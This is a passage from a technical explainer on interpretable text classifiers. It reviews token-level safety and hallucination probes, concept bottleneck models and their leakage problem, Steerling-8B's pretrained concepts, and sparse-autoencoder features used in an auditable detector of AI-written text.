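The third token alone looks strongly negative, but the text so far still scores positive. The last score in the second row is always the classifier's score for the complete text, including for a perceptron, because the input at the last token is the ordinary mean.

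Jiao and colleagues tested SIREN's token-level scoring on reasoning traces from the Think benchmark in which people had marked the unsafe passage. They checked whether SIREN had flagged the text by the end of that passage, and again 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens later, using a probability threshold of 0.5. Although SIREN was trained only on complete texts, it caught more unsafe traces at every position than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that has a modified design and was trained on token labels.

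However, the test measures only the share of unsafe traces that a system catches, so a detector that called everything harmful would get a perfect score. The result doesn't show how often SIREN would interrupt harmless reasoning. SIREN also did better on Qwen3-0.6B than on the larger Qwen3-4B, and Jiao and colleagues don't have a firm explanation for this.

Averaging over the text so far can also delay detection. Suppose a linear rule gives 1,000 harmless tokens a logit of −1 each, then gives each harmful token that follows a logit of 5. The running score doesn't rise above zero until more than 200 harmful tokens have arrived. Scoring each token alone would react immediately, but also to every stray word. Jiao and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold as the response goes on, which could reduce the delay, but they don't test this.

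### Classifiers trained on labelled tokens

A more direct approach is to train the classifier to score single tokens from the start. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet checked each name, date and citation by searching the web, then marked the exact words as supported or unsupported. The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden states of single tokens, so there was no pooling to remove afterwards.

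Even these labels can mark correct tokens as wrong. If a model writes "born in 2002" and only the last two digits are wrong, the label still covers the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses. The first compares every token's score with its label. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each marked phrase, so a wrong phrase needs just one high score, while every score in a correct phrase must be low. Training starts with the first loss and gradually moves to the second.

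On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which generates several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported items, the probe found 65% of the unsupported ones, and a version that also trained small additions to the language model's layers found 72%. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

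Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and training on more trivia didn't close the gap. Given this gap, it would be risky to assume that a rule trained on whole reviews works on single words.

With labelled passages, researchers can measure whether a detector finds the right place in a text. *SIRIN* (2026) compares probes with language models fine-tuned to mark hallucinated passages. The probe with the highest AUROC scored 76.0%, about the same as a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B at 75.8%. But the passages the probe marked had only 59.6% overlap with the labelled ones, compared with 69.3% for Qwen3-4B. Comparing only whole-text labels would not have revealed this difference.

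Labels also expose individual mistakes that would otherwise look convincing. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) tests a method that looks for the part of an answer where the language model was least confident. In one answer, the method correctly picked out "opposed Indian" in a false claim about France and the Vietnam War. In another, people had marked a paragraph on baking hard-boiled eggs as unsupported, but the method highlighted a different part of the text.

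Accuracy can mislead when most tokens belong to one class. In one test set in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), about 71% of tokens were not hallucinated, so a detector that never flagged anything would be about that accurate. Obeso and colleagues avoid this problem by using AUROC, but they calculate it only over the items that Claude had marked, so false alarms on the words in between don't count against the probe.

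The labels can be wrong too. A person agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test, Claude found 729 of the 904 errors that the researchers had inserted, and it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Some errors also have no obvious location in the text. If an answer gives the wrong year for a real scientist joining a real academy, the year is the mistake, but if the scientist never joined, both names are correct and only the relationship is false.

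Researchers could test SPIN's token scores in a similar way with little new labelling, because one of its datasets, SST-2, comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people rated the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence. They would have to decide in advance which rating a token's score should match, since "good" is positive but "not good" is negative. For a left-to-right model, the fairest comparison is with a phrase that ends at that token, because the model has already processed "not" when it reaches "good".

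## Named concepts and learned features in place of neurons

The neurons in a neuron-selection classifier have no reliable names. Two alternatives keep the linear rule but replace the neurons. A concept bottleneck starts with named concepts, such as "overpriced", and trains a network to score each one. A sparse autoencoder learns new features from a network's activations, and people or language models name them afterwards. Concepts and learned features are easier to interpret than neurons, but their names can still be wrong or incomplete.

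### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps:

c = φ(x), then y = ψ(c)

Here φ is a network that turns the text x into a list of concept scores c, and ψ is a rule that predicts the label y from those scores alone. In the original version, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, ψ is a weighted sum like SPIN's rule, but its inputs are concepts such as "overpriced" instead of anonymous neurons. One training loss compares each concept score with a label for whether the concept is present, and the other compares the prediction with the true answer.

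The second set of labels is expensive, since someone has to check every training text for every concept. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, found a cheap substitute. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. Then they used a sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, to score each concept j on each text:

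sⱼ(x) = E(cⱼ) · E(x)

E(cⱼ) is the vector for the concept's name and E(x) is the vector for the text. Using these vectors replaced more than 266 million questions to a language model on the largest dataset.

The scores were often wrong, so they added a correction. If a concept came from ChatGPT's list for a different class than the text's true label, they set its score to zero. They also set negative scores to zero. They then trained RoBERTa, with an extra layer of one unit per concept, to reproduce the corrected scores. Finally, they trained a linear rule on those units with an elastic-net penalty. They call the result CB-LLM. (They also built a version that generates text.)

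| Dataset | Concepts | CB-LLM, no correction | CB-LLM, corrected | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 90.12% | 94.07% | 94.62% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 248 | 93.12% | 98.06% | 97.78% |
| AG News (news topics) | 216 | 90.09% | 94.53% | 95.08% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 476 | 98.31% | 99.28% | 99.17% |

With the correction, CB-LLM is about as accurate as the ordinary fine-tuned network. Without it, accuracy is 3.6 points lower on average. CB-LLM's lead over an earlier approach, in which a language model labels the concepts, also depends on the correction. In Sun and colleagues' own results, the uncorrected version is behind that approach on three of the four datasets, although they write that even this version clearly outperforms it.

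### Hidden information in a concept score

A concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem known as leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. Leakage can happen even when every score is accurate for its own concept. The table shows invented scores for two concepts, "mentions the price" and "mentions the bill", that always occur together.

| Review | "Mentions the price" | "Mentions the bill" | 100 × (price − bill) |
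|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, discusses cost | 0.91 | 0.90 | +1 |
| Negative, discusses cost | 0.89 | 0.90 | −1 |
| Positive, doesn't discuss cost | 0.11 | 0.10 | +1 |
| Negative, doesn't discuss cost | 0.09 | 0.10 | −1 |

Both scores are near 0.9 when the review discusses cost and near 0.1 when it doesn't, but the network also adds 0.01 to the first score for positive reviews and subtracts 0.01 for negative ones. The second score cancels out the part of the first that reflects cost, and the rule uses the small difference that remains to get every label right. Anyone checking the scores would still conclude that they work. A reader would see that the price contributed +91 and the bill −90, and could easily invent an explanation.

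CB-LLM's correction makes a similar problem likely. Suppose a review praises the food and complains about the price, and scores 0.6 for "amazing flavours" and 0.5 for "overpriced". The correction changes the second score to zero if the review is labelled positive, and the first if it is labelled negative. The network therefore learns to give "overpriced" a high score only when the review complains about the price and is also negative overall. This requires it to predict the label before it scores the concept, much like the network that supplied v to the rule z = 10v − 5.

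The network doesn't fully learn this. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a customer loved the lobster tails but complained about the price, and concepts from both classes were active. The classifier labelled the review negative, but when the researchers removed "overpriced" from the rule, "amazing flavours" and "generous portion sizes" dominated and the label became positive.

Across the whole test set, removing "overpriced" changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly implying that something was overpriced. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the concept works as intended, which is mostly fair. But the other 564 predictions also depended on "overpriced", even though the language model found no clear complaint about price in those reviews. It may have misclassified some of them, but leakage would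 produce the same pattern.

The crowd-worker study of CB-LLM can't settle whether its concept scores contain hidden information about the label. Workers saw the texts that scored highest for a concept and rated how well the concept's name fitted, from 1 to 5. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the earlier approach 2.75, although the two tied at 3.47 on film reviews. The texts that score highest for "overpriced" probably do complain about prices. The hidden information would show up in mixed reviews, where the label changes the score.

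### Attempts to limit leakage

A simple way to reduce leakage, used by Koh and colleagues, is to train the final rule on the true concept labels instead of the network's scores. In the table above, the true labels for the two concepts are identical, so their difference is always zero and the rule could learn nothing from it. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would also remove the hidden information in this example, but it would give a mild complaint the same score as a furious one.

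Another approach is to count the concepts a rule uses. With hundreds of slightly leaky scores, a rule can combine a lot of information that the concept names don't describe. Sun and colleagues mention a measure from image classification, the number of effective concepts, which lets researchers compare models that use equally many. They don't report it for CB-LLM. Its lists of 208 to 476 concepts are much longer than the 32 that most participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study would accept, although the penalty on the final rule reduces the number it uses.

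Information can also leak in the opposite direction. A model that writes text needs more than a few named concepts, so the text-generating version of CB-LLM has an unnamed layer alongside the named one. If the unnamed layer also represents "sports", the model can write about sports without using the unit named "sports". Sun and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to detect the named concepts in the unnamed layer, while training the layer to prevent that detection.

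They tested this by setting one named unit to a high value and checking whether the generated text matched it. With the extra training, the success rate rose from 52% to 85% on news topics and from 21% to 76% on encyclopedia topics. This is good evidence that the named units had more influence on the text, but it doesn't show that the names describe everything those units represent.

### Concepts in pretraining

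The most ambitious version so far is Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues built concepts into its pretraining. The model generates text, but a classifier could use its concept scores, averaged over a review, as named inputs.

The team first needed a list of concepts broad enough for general text. A language model generated about 500 million short tags, 14 million of them distinct, for 44 million passages. The team grouped tags with similar meanings, dropped incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 named concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus, passage by passage. These labels were fairly rough. When a language model rated how strongly the labelled concepts were present, the average was 2.94 on a scale where 3 means "moderately present" and 5 means "very strongly present".

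Steerling-8B splits its last hidden state, h, into three parts:

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers the named concepts. Each has a score kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector Kᵢ. The second sum covers about 101,000 further "concepts" that have no labels in training, and ε is the remainder. To get the logit for an output word y, the model multiplies the hidden state by that word's vector, W_y. The logit therefore splits in the same way:

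logit(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

At each token, the final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, so a reader would have up to 160 terms and a remainder to consider.

The split is exact by definition, since ε is whatever the two sums leave out. Madsen and colleagues measured the concepts' share of the logit by adding up the absolute values of the parts. The share was 87.6% before instruction tuning and 89.3% after.

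This share includes the unnamed concepts. Suppose the named concepts contribute 0.5 to a logit, the unnamed ones 6.5 and the remainder 1.0. The share would be 7/8, or 87.5%, although the named concepts supply only about 6%. The share alone isn't enough to tell how close Steerling-8B is to this example. The remainder also matters more than its small share suggests. When the team tried removing it, the model lost enough ability that they kept it.

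They also used Koh and colleagues' remedy for leakage, but only for part of the training. At first the model always used the true labels for the named concepts, and for most of pretraining it used them half the time. By the end of the next stage it relied entirely on its own scores. This sensibly prepared the model for use, when it must rely on those scores, but it also removed the protection against leakage.

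They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Their measure of this overlap rose from 1.55 before instruction tuning to 2.86 after it. The measure detects only linear relationships and doesn't test whether a score matches its name.

### The cost in benchmark scores

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8, ranging from 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for five other models.

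These gaps don't measure how much interpretability hurts performance, because the other models were trained on different data with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues ran a fairer test by training much smaller models with and without concepts on the same data. The models with concepts improved slightly faster as computation increased, probably because a fixed list of 33,732 concepts hampers a tiny model more than a large one. The concept parts make up about 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter core but only 4% of Steerling-8B.

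### Checking the names with people

A language model wrote the concept names, and it could have given a plausible name to a meaningless group of tags. To test this, Madsen and colleagues made a list of typical words for each of 100 concepts. They ranked words by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which is how common a word is in passages labelled with the concept, divided by how common it is overall. If "pitcher" were 100 times as common in passages about baseball as in all text, its lift would be 100.

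Nine people saw only these words and tried to name the concept. They said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Other people in the study | 3.50 |
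| Concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in the same subject area | 2.08 |

People therefore preferred the language model's names to the ones their colleagues gave. This supports the naming method, but the word lists came from the labelled passages, not from Steerling-8B, so a concept can have a good name even if the model's score for it measures something else.

Two other tests used the model itself. In the first, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words its vector promotes most, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. In the second, the team added concept vectors to the model's hidden states while it generated text, and a judge rated how strongly each of 72 random concepts appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25, compared with 0.03 for an earlier checkpoint without added vectors. The vectors clearly promote their named topics, but a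 "sports" score that also encoded gender would pass both tests, because its vector would still promote words about sports.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Concept bottlenecks can find only what is on the list. A sparse autoencoder needs no list, and researchers can train one on an existing language model without changing it. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of features f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

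f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinearity, often ReLU. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second is an L1 penalty on the features, so only a few should be active at once. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space.

The earlier example of superposition shows why this can separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. Two neurons represented praise as (1, 0), weather as (0, 1) and cooking as (1, 1). An autoencoder with a direction of length 1 for each concept could rebuild the activations (1, 1) from praise and weather, each with a value of 1, or from cooking alone, with a value of 1.41. Training favours cooking alone because the penalty is smaller for a total of 1.41 than for a total of 2. This is the correct interpretation if praise and weather rarely occur together.

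The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend heavily on its settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. An autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it kept the 20 largest features for each input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. For a real language model, nobody has a list of true features to compare with.

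A feature can also stay at zero when its concept is present. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for praise and another for the word "superb". The second may represent the praise in "superb" as well as the word itself, so the first stays at zero there. Researchers call this absorption. A classifier with a weight only on the praise feature would then miss "superb", one of the clearest compliments a review can contain.

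### How the baseline changes the verdict

Two studies from 2025 disagree about whether these features help with classification. Gallifant and colleagues reported good results on Gemma models, while Kantamneni and colleagues found much less benefit. Lamsiyah and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. The positive results compare feature classifiers with a classifier on the last token's hidden state. When Kantamneni and colleagues also tried classifiers that combined the ordinary activations of all tokens using learned weights, much of the features' apparent advantage disappeared.

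Suppose features pooled over a whole review reach 92%, ordinary activations pooled over the review also reach 92%, and the last hidden state reaches 88%. The four-point gain over the last hidden state comes from using the whole review, but a comparison with the last hidden state alone would credit it to the features. The comparison between SPIN and the last layer had the same weakness.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies looked at pooling, and that separating the causes would require using the same model, data, feature selection and classifier. The prompt can matter just as much. In another study they cite, a method using features for sentiment raised F1 by 37.19 points with one prompt and by 2.96 with another.

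They recommend that someone who already knows what to predict start with a well-tuned probe on the ordinary activations. They think features are more worthwhile for discovering something or reusing the same vocabulary for many questions. Dugan and colleagues similarly see readability, not accuracy, as the main benefit.

### A detector of AI-written text

Dugan and colleagues built a classifier that resembles SPIN but uses features instead of neurons. They trained autoencoders on four layers of Gemma 2 2B, took each feature's maximum over the text, joined these maximums from all four layers and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty.

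Before that last step, they removed every feature they couldn't describe well. Gemini, Google's language model, read passages with different levels of a feature and wrote a description of at most 20 words. It then used the description to predict the feature's level in 50 documents. They kept only features whose predicted and true levels had a correlation of at least 0.7. A feature's level in a document was its maximum value there, which is also what the classifier uses. These descriptions therefore apply to the pooled values in the rule, unlike most neuron descriptions.

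The table gives F1 for several detectors. The first column of results is for text from the same source as the training data, and the other two are for text from new sources.

| Detector | Familiar text | COLING test | RAID test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and style counts | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Described features of fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
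| Described features of original Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

(For the last row, the team adjusted the autoencoders to the detection data but left Gemma unchanged.)

Making the fine-tuned detector readable lowered its score by only 1.2 points on familiar text. On the COLING test, the original model's features scored 17 points higher than the fine-tuned network. But the autoencoder may not be responsible for this gain. The main comparison omits a plain linear probe on the original Gemma's activations, the baseline that changed the conclusion in the earlier dispute. Dugan and colleagues suspect that Gemma had already learned to represent AI-written text in a way that a linear rule can use. If so, a plain probe might do just as well. Blicharz and Grunwald's results with a few dozen BERT neurons make this more plausible, though they used different data.

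The descriptions helped to find the shortcuts that made every trained detector nearly perfect on peer reviews from machine-learning conferences. One feature responded to double colons after bold section headings, which appeared in 11 human reviews and 54,293 written by GPT-4o. Another responded to the word "seem" used to express an opinion, which was far more common in human reviews. Unlike the verdict v or the sentiment neuron, these terms are much simpler than the label, so they help to explain it.

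To test the explanations, the team had Gemini rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time, then compared each feature's stated importance with the resulting change in the logit. For the filtered classifiers, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.81 on peer reviews and 0.41 to 0.62 on general text. The rewrites also changed other features somewhat, so the test can't fully isolate any one feature. But like the direct tests described earlier, it has the advantage of changing the text itself.

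About half of the sampled descriptions were still too broad. For example, if a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" appears nowhere else in the data, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. It would fail if someone used the detector on text where "Tom" follows other words.

### Random autoencoders

A 2026 finding raises doubts about how researchers evaluate features in general. According to Madsen and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues found that random versions of sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some standard tests, including classification with a few features and experiments that edit features to change the model's behaviour. Separately, training the same autoencoder from different random starting points produced different sets of features.

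SPIN's results with random neurons make the classification result less surprising, because a random feature is roughly a random weighted sum of neurons, and an autoencoder provides thousands of such features to choose from.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such results mainly as a problem with the tests. They also discuss a study in which randomising the language model instead of the autoencoder gave similar overall scores in several settings. They conclude that these scores may not distinguish what a model has learned from structure that exists without training. This is a reasonable defence of trained features, which could still be better in ways the tests miss. But it also makes a good score poor evidence that the features are meaningful.

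Dugan and colleagues' filter is a partial answer, because each feature needs a description that predicts its values on other documents. The answer would be stronger if random features mostly failed the filter, which would be easy to check.

### Neurons, concepts and features compared

The last row of the table uses a different comparison for each method, so it can't rank them.

| | Neurons (SPIN) | Concepts (CB-LLM) | Concepts (Steerling-8B) | Features (AI-text detector) |
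|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the terms | Nobody | ChatGPT, before training | A language model, before training | Gemini, after training |
| How people or models check the names | No names to check | Crowd workers rate the texts with the highest scores | People rate names against typical words; a language model checks the words each concept promotes | Gemini predicts each feature's level in other documents |
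| What remains unexplained | What the values mean and how the network computes them | How the network computes the scores, and any label information hidden in them | The unnamed concepts, the remainder and the network before them | How the network computes the features, and triggers that the descriptions get wrong |
| Accuracy | 3 points below a fine-tuned DistilBERT on IMDb | From 0.6 points below fine-tuned RoBERTa to 0.3 above | 6 points below the average of six older models with more computation | With the original Gemma, 7 points below the fine-tuned network on familiar text and 17 above on the COLING test |

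Whether named concepts or learned features are the better choice depends on whether someone already knows what to look for. A restaurant owner who wants to know how much price complaints affect a review's label can add "overpriced" to the list of concepts and check its score on mixed reviews. But hardly anyone would have thought to list double colons after bold headings, which Dugan and colleagues found only because the features didn't come from a list.
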